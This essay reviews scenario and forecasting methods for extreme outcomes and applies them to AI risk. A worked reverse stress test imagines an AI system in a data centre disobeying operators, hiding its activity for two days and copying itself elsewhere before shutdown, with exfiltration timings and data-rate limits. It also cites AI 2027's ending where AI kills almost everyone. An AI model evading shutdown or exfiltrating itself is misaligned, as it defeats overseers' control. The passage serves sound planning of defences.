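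In the Shell-style method, people judge whether an outcome is plausible before anyone writes a scenario about it. In Dator's method, the scenario comes first, so nobody has to argue that collapse is plausible before the group considers it. He found this necessary because, for most of his career, people did not want to consider collapse, especially of their own organisation. Even futurists who used similar sets of scenarios left collapse out to please clients. That changed after the 2008 financial crisis.

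In August 2006, more than 500 people in Hawaii spent 45 minutes in each of two simulated futures, in rooms with props, sounds and "representatives from the future". State of Hawaii (2011) records a later exercise that also used all four types of future. So the method is practical, but Dator does not compare the resulting plans with plans made without it. FoAM's *Four Generic Futures*, a guide for facilitators, warns that the four stories can become clichés without careful guidance.

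Dator also claims, without support, that all four types are equally probable in the long run. But when he taught students about space travel, he split continued growth into two futures, making five, and the probability of a future can't depend on how many categories he uses.

Dator's method has two gaps when applied to AI. First, a team can choose a pandemic as its required collapse scenario and never discuss AI. Second, Dator counts human extinction as a form of collapse, but his instructions ask people to find a way to live successfully in whatever future they are given, which is impossible if humans are extinct.

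### Working backwards from a disaster

*Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Wright and Goodwin, 2009) proposes starting from an organisation's objectives. Suppose a health service's objective is to treat emergency patients on time, and it uses AI to assign staff and operating theatres.

1. The team estimates the best and worst results it could get. It decides that the worst is a day's delay for 5% of emergency operations.
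2. It lists what affects the result, such as software faults, cyberattacks and the number of staff who can still do the job by hand.
3. It makes the worst result more extreme, for example no emergency operations for a week, and asks whether any combination of these factors, or a new one, could cause it.
4. If somebody finds a believable cause, the team goes further still. If nobody does, it stops and writes down why.
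5. It ranks the factors by how much they widen the range of results.

The team still stops at what it finds implausible, but it first has to look for a cause and write down a reason that others can check. Asking for "surprising" values also widened people's ranges in the house-price experiment, but nobody had to explain how such a value could come about.

People may miss causes when they work backwards, as they did with the incomplete diagrams of why a car won't start. Wright and Goodwin therefore suggest telling participants that the disaster has already happened and asking what caused it. They cite a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in which this change of perspective led people to name more causes. A longer list is useful, but the extra causes may not be the important ones.

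Wright and Goodwin describe scenario workshops that one of them ran for a large British defence company, where participants sometimes proposed meteor strikes or alien invasions. Such events don't grow out of anything happening now, so they don't fit a method based on chains of causes. Wright and Goodwin would put them on a separate list of crises and filter it by perceived likelihood and impact. This filter could exclude an AI catastrophe again if the people applying it thought it very unlikely.

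### A reverse stress test of a shutdown plan

Banks use a stricter version of working backwards. In an ordinary stress test, a bank assumes a shock, such as a 30% fall in house prices, and calculates its losses. In a reverse stress test, it assumes that it has failed and looks for shocks that would be enough to cause the failure. British regulators made many financial firms do this after the 2008 crisis. In such a test, Lehman Brothers would have calculated how large its mortgage losses had to be for it to fail.

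It is hard to say how well these tests work because banks generally keep the results private, and a bank that survives may never have been in danger.

The same procedure can test an AI policy. Suppose a government has a plan for what to do if an AI system in a company's data centre stops obeying its operators. Under the plan, the company detects the problem, outside experts confirm it, a minister orders a shutdown, and the company carries it out.

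1. **Define failure.** The plan fails if the system copies itself to computers elsewhere before the shutdown. Engineers think copying would take 72 hours.
2. **Time the plan.** Detection takes 30 hours, confirmation 12, the minister's decision 20 and the shutdown 6. The total is 68 hours, so the plan works with four hours to spare.
3. **Find the breaking point.** Any extra delay of more than four hours makes the plan fail.
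4. **Assume that it failed, and explain why.** The alert came on a Saturday. Lawyers disputed the minister's powers. Hospitals depended on the system, so nobody wanted to switch it off. The system hid what it was doing for two days.
5. **Change the plan.** The government gives a named official the power to order a temporary shutdown, which cuts the decision to four hours.
6. **Test it again.** The plan now survives a bad weekend but still fails if the system goes undetected for more than 50 hours. The team adds limits on how fast data can leave the data centre, so that copying would take 240 hours.

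| Hours | Original plan | With the official's power | With limits on data too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Confirm | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Decide | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Shut down | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 68 | 52 | 52 |
| Time the system needs to copy itself | 72 | 72 | 240 |
| Time to spare | 4 | 20 | 188 |

7. **Look for failures that speed can't fix.** If a thief stole the model last month, a copy is already running somewhere else. The government needs a different plan for that, or a written decision to accept the risk.

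The team still has to decide whether the official's power is worth having. Suppose it would lead to one mistaken shutdown every five years, costing £20 million each time, or an average of £4 million a year. If an escape would cost £10 billion, the power pays for itself as long as it lowers the annual chance of an escape by more than 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500.

The test can mislead if its figures are wrong. If copying takes ten hours, and the limits on data slow it in the same proportion, the system escapes after about 33 hours and even the improved plan fails. But a team that had dismissed the escape as implausible would not have learned that its plan had a four-hour margin.

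### Searching thousands of futures

Robust decision making uses a computer to search for conditions in which a plan fails. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities. In a thesis on deep uncertainty, Ram (2012) describes the aim as finding options that perform acceptably across a range of futures.

An analyst starts with a plan and a simple model, runs the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions, and looks for what the failures have in common. The planners then change the plan and test it again. Suppose a country has five million office workers and plans to retrain 100,000 a year. The analyst varies the share of their jobs that AI eventually replaces, from 0% to 60%, and the time this takes, from two to 20 years. The plan fails whenever AI replaces more than 2% of the jobs a year. Officials can then discuss whether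 a loss that fast is credible enough to prepare for, without first agreeing on a forecast.

If the analyst spreads the combinations evenly, the plan fails in 63% of them. That share isn't the probability of failure, because it depends on the ranges the analyst chooses. Letting the change take up to 40 years instead of 20 lowers it to 34%, without any new evidence about AI.

The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added, so this needs a computer. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and 15,116,544 possible combinations. Kilian's team used an expert survey to reduce these to four scenarios, so the result was only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. Robust decision making skips this reduction and keeps all the combinations.

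The method can't find an outcome that its model leaves out, though. The retraining model contains no AI that resists control, so no number of runs would produce one. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for droughts and climate change, for which good models exist, but nobody has an equally good model of how people might lose control of AI.

### Playing the other side

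In a role-play exercise, participants act as governments, companies or other groups and respond to each other's decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of advanced AI, teams representing states and technology companies choose what research to fund and which policies to adopt, and facilitators work out the results before the next round. A team that wants to be careful may speed up anyway because it thinks a rival is about to overtake it.

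Avin (2024) surveyed ways to study AI's future in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, and that survey led to the game. He calls workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools available. He also warns against focusing only on utopias and dystopias, since the space between them is large and less explored.

Role-play has better evidence behind it than most of these methods. In 2002, Kesten Green tested ways to predict how six real conflicts had ended. People who only read a description were right 28% of the time, and game theory experts 37%. Groups who acted out the conflict reached the real outcome 64% of the time. Participants chose from a short list of possible decisions, and the conflicts were ordinary ones between people and organisations. This suggests role-play could help predict, for example, whether a company would obey a shutdown order. It can't show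 what a superintelligent system would do, because nobody knows how to play one.

A crisis exercise can also expose practical gaps. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a critical paper for the Brookings Institution, gives the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. The exercise revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity, state and federal officials clashed over policy, and policymakers understood biological attacks poorly. These lessons did not depend on a smallpox attack being likely. The published lessons from Intelligence Rising come mainly from facilitators who watched dozens of games, and there seems to be no study of whether players later made different decisions at work.

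### One long story: *AI 2027*

A team can also write out an extreme outcome in enough detail that readers can follow every step, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did for superintelligence in *AI 2027*. They started from the present and wrote a few months of the story at a time, asking at each stage what would happen next. They also interviewed experts and extended current trends, and they started over from scratch many times. They didn't aim for a particular ending, but after finishing one in which the AI race continues, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

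The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI, and by mid-year the Chinese government is centralizing the country's AI research to catch up. In the ending where the race continues, AI eventually kills almost everyone.

Because the story has dates and numbers, its writers could later check it and find that its timeline had been too fast, which they couldn't have done with a vaguer scenario. The story also reached people in power, including JD Vance, the American vice-president, who said in May 2025 that he had read it, though this doesn't show whether it improved any decision.

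Critics objected most to the forecasts behind the story. The blogger titotal pointed out that one version of the model predicted explosive progress within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. This happened because the model assumed ever-shorter doubling times, the same assumption that sends the OECD's fastest trajectory to infinity. The group accepted some of the criticism and changed its model. It then pushed its forecast dates later by several years, and during 2026 moved them earlier again.

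The title also caused confusion, because readers who remembered only that would have thought the group more confident in 2027 than it was. When the story came out, 2027 was close to the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, but he thought a later date was more likely than not, and some of his co-writers expected an even later one.

### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, spreads its detail across five scenarios, each with two endings. They range from "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits, to "Take-off", which includes superintelligence. Another scenario can end in a war over Taiwan. The main set therefore includes extreme outcomes at both ends of the range.

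The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine factors, chosen from a list of 25. The nine included whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether anyone knows how to keep very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals. Each factor could be yes or no, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with the help of 20 experts from outside the AI industry.

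Two of its exclusions together removed 192 of the 512 combinations, all from the half in which AI does not greatly speed up research. The first dropped futures in which alignment is also unsolved, because the team thought misalignment mattered less there. The second dropped futures with an AI arms race, which the team called unrealistic without automated research. The second exclusion is doubtful, since states have raced to build nuclear weapons and rockets, which could not improve themselves.

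The team considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because they wanted readers to take each future seriously. But their key takeaways include "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which is a judgement of probability. The Plateau scenario has also matched events poorly. In it, progress has levelled off further by late 2026, but real AI systems were solving famous problems in mathematics at that time.

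The experts the team consulted included Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*, and Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD's trajectories. Because of this overlap, the appearance of superintelligence in all three studies does not reflect three independent opinions.

### Why detail is persuasive

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because the details explain how one event leads to another.

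Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known version of their experiment, they described Linda, who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

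Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave 115 of them questions about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The group given the invasion as a cause had an average estimate (geometric mean) of 0.47%, more than three times the other group's 0.14%.

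Splitting a category has a similar effect. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, splitting raised the total from 32% to 53%. More than nine in ten deaths were actually natural, so splitting brought the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth and pushed the one for unnatural causes further away. This happened because splitting raises the total for whichever category is split, whether or not the total was too low.

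Working through scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters.

Sceptics can also make the opposite mistake. One who multiplies the probabilities of the ten steps in a takeover story and gets 11% has estimated the chance of that story only. The total chance of a takeover must also include the many other ways AI could escape human control.

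### The Brookings critique

Montgomery and Nelson call the habit of predicting the effects of new technology with fictional scenarios "futurethink". They accept that considering what is possible, without assigning probabilities, can help when people would otherwise round a small probability down to zero. American officials rounded down in this way before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they judged a plot to use aircraft as weapons highly unlikely and did not act on warnings.

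When scenarios come without probabilities, readers still supply their own. They may focus on one scenario, or judge how likely it is by how much it frightens them. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for one encouraged the government to keep weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. An AI scenario could do similar damage if it led a government to race a rival to superintelligence.

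Fiction can have the same influence. President Clinton increased spending on defences against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot. The extra spending may still have been sensible, so the example is stronger evidence that fiction can influence budgets than that it leads to bad spending decisions.

Montgomery and Nelson's remedy is less convincing than their diagnosis. They want scenario writers to make a "minimal rewrite of the future", with no major break in technological trends. This would rule out stories in which humanity soon reaches the "singularity", or which need machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. In 2020 the rule would probably have excluded a story in which AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Williams recounts that this happened in November 2026. The rule reduces the danger of vivid stories, but it again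 leaves out the extreme outcomes that such stories were meant to include. Their other advice, to commission varied scenarios and involve technical experts, doesn't have this drawback.

### Estimating very small probabilities

If vivid stories distort judgement, foresight exercises can also ask for probabilities, but these are hard to estimate for rare events. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that human forecasters are useful for events with a chance of roughly 5% to 95%, and warns that the usual scores penalise people too little for ignoring tail risks.

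A forecaster could treat every disaster with a 1% chance as impossible and still rank near the top on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who always says 0% does worse than one who says 1% by an average of only 0.01², or 0.0001.

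Taleb and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Probability Conflation* that the chance of a disaster tells you little about its size, and that small errors in a tail probability produce huge errors in the estimated loss. In a fat-tailed distribution with an exponent of 1.1, the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded is 66 times the smallest loss, and the loss that has a 0.1% chance is 534 times the smallest. A forecaster who can't distinguish between those two probabilities could therefore misjudge the loss by a factor of about eight.

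In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock and his co-writers asked how anyone could justify extreme precautions without at least an unspoken judgement of how likely the disaster was. That is a good question, because a government can't take extreme precautions against everything. But they also admitted that it was unclear how much the techniques that produce superforecasters improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

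The wording of the question also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds than when asked for percentages. One reason may be that a percentage scale leaves little room at the bottom, so somebody who thinks a disaster is almost impossible writes 1%. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) reports a similar effect in experiments, sports betting and official inflation surveys, where people's answers shifted with an uninformative default suggested by the question's design, even when they were paid for accuracy.

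Organisers can offer a scale on which each step is ten times smaller than the last, or ask whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than a familiar rare event, such as being struck by lightning this year (roughly one in a million). They can also ask the question in two formats and have people reconsider if their answers disagree. These techniques let people express very small probabilities, but they may not make the answers more accurate. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's plan for its next existential-risk tournament, lists finding and validating better methods as one of five aims.

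### Pairing stories with estimates

Suppose a panel estimates a 2% chance that people lose control of an AI system by 2035, by any route. It then reads a detailed story of one such loss and gives that story a 6% chance. These estimates contradict each other, since one route can't be likelier than all routes together, but the panel can notice this only because it also estimated the overall chance.

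The organisers still don't know which answer to correct. The story's detail may have misled the panel. Or 2% may have been too low because the panel had missed a route that the story showed them, much as a full diagram reminds people why a car might not start. The organisers could test this by giving the panel an equally detailed story in which people keep control. If the estimate drops back to 2%, the first story's vividness probably caused most of the increase. Wright and Goodwin also recommend using several scenarios with different chains of causes, so that people don't become too confident in one.

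It also helps if the people who estimate the probabilities didn't write the stories, because someone who has spent months making a takeover believable is badly placed to judge how likely it is. It helps too if they estimate the probability of the broad outcome rather than of the specific plot.

None of this makes the broad estimate accurate. Convergence Analysis cites a study of a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress in which the combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Convergence Analysis suggests using scenarios to find out which questions are worth forecasting. If a policy works in some scenarios but fails in others, it is useful to forecast which group is more likely.

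Forecasters can be scored on events that would have to come before extinction, though not on extinction itself. For example, until the limits on data are in place, the shutdown plan fails if an AI system can hide its activity for more than 50 hours. A government could ask forecasters for the chance that a leading model does this in a safety test by the end of next year. The answer will be known soon enough to score them, and if it is yes, officials would know to install the limits immediately.
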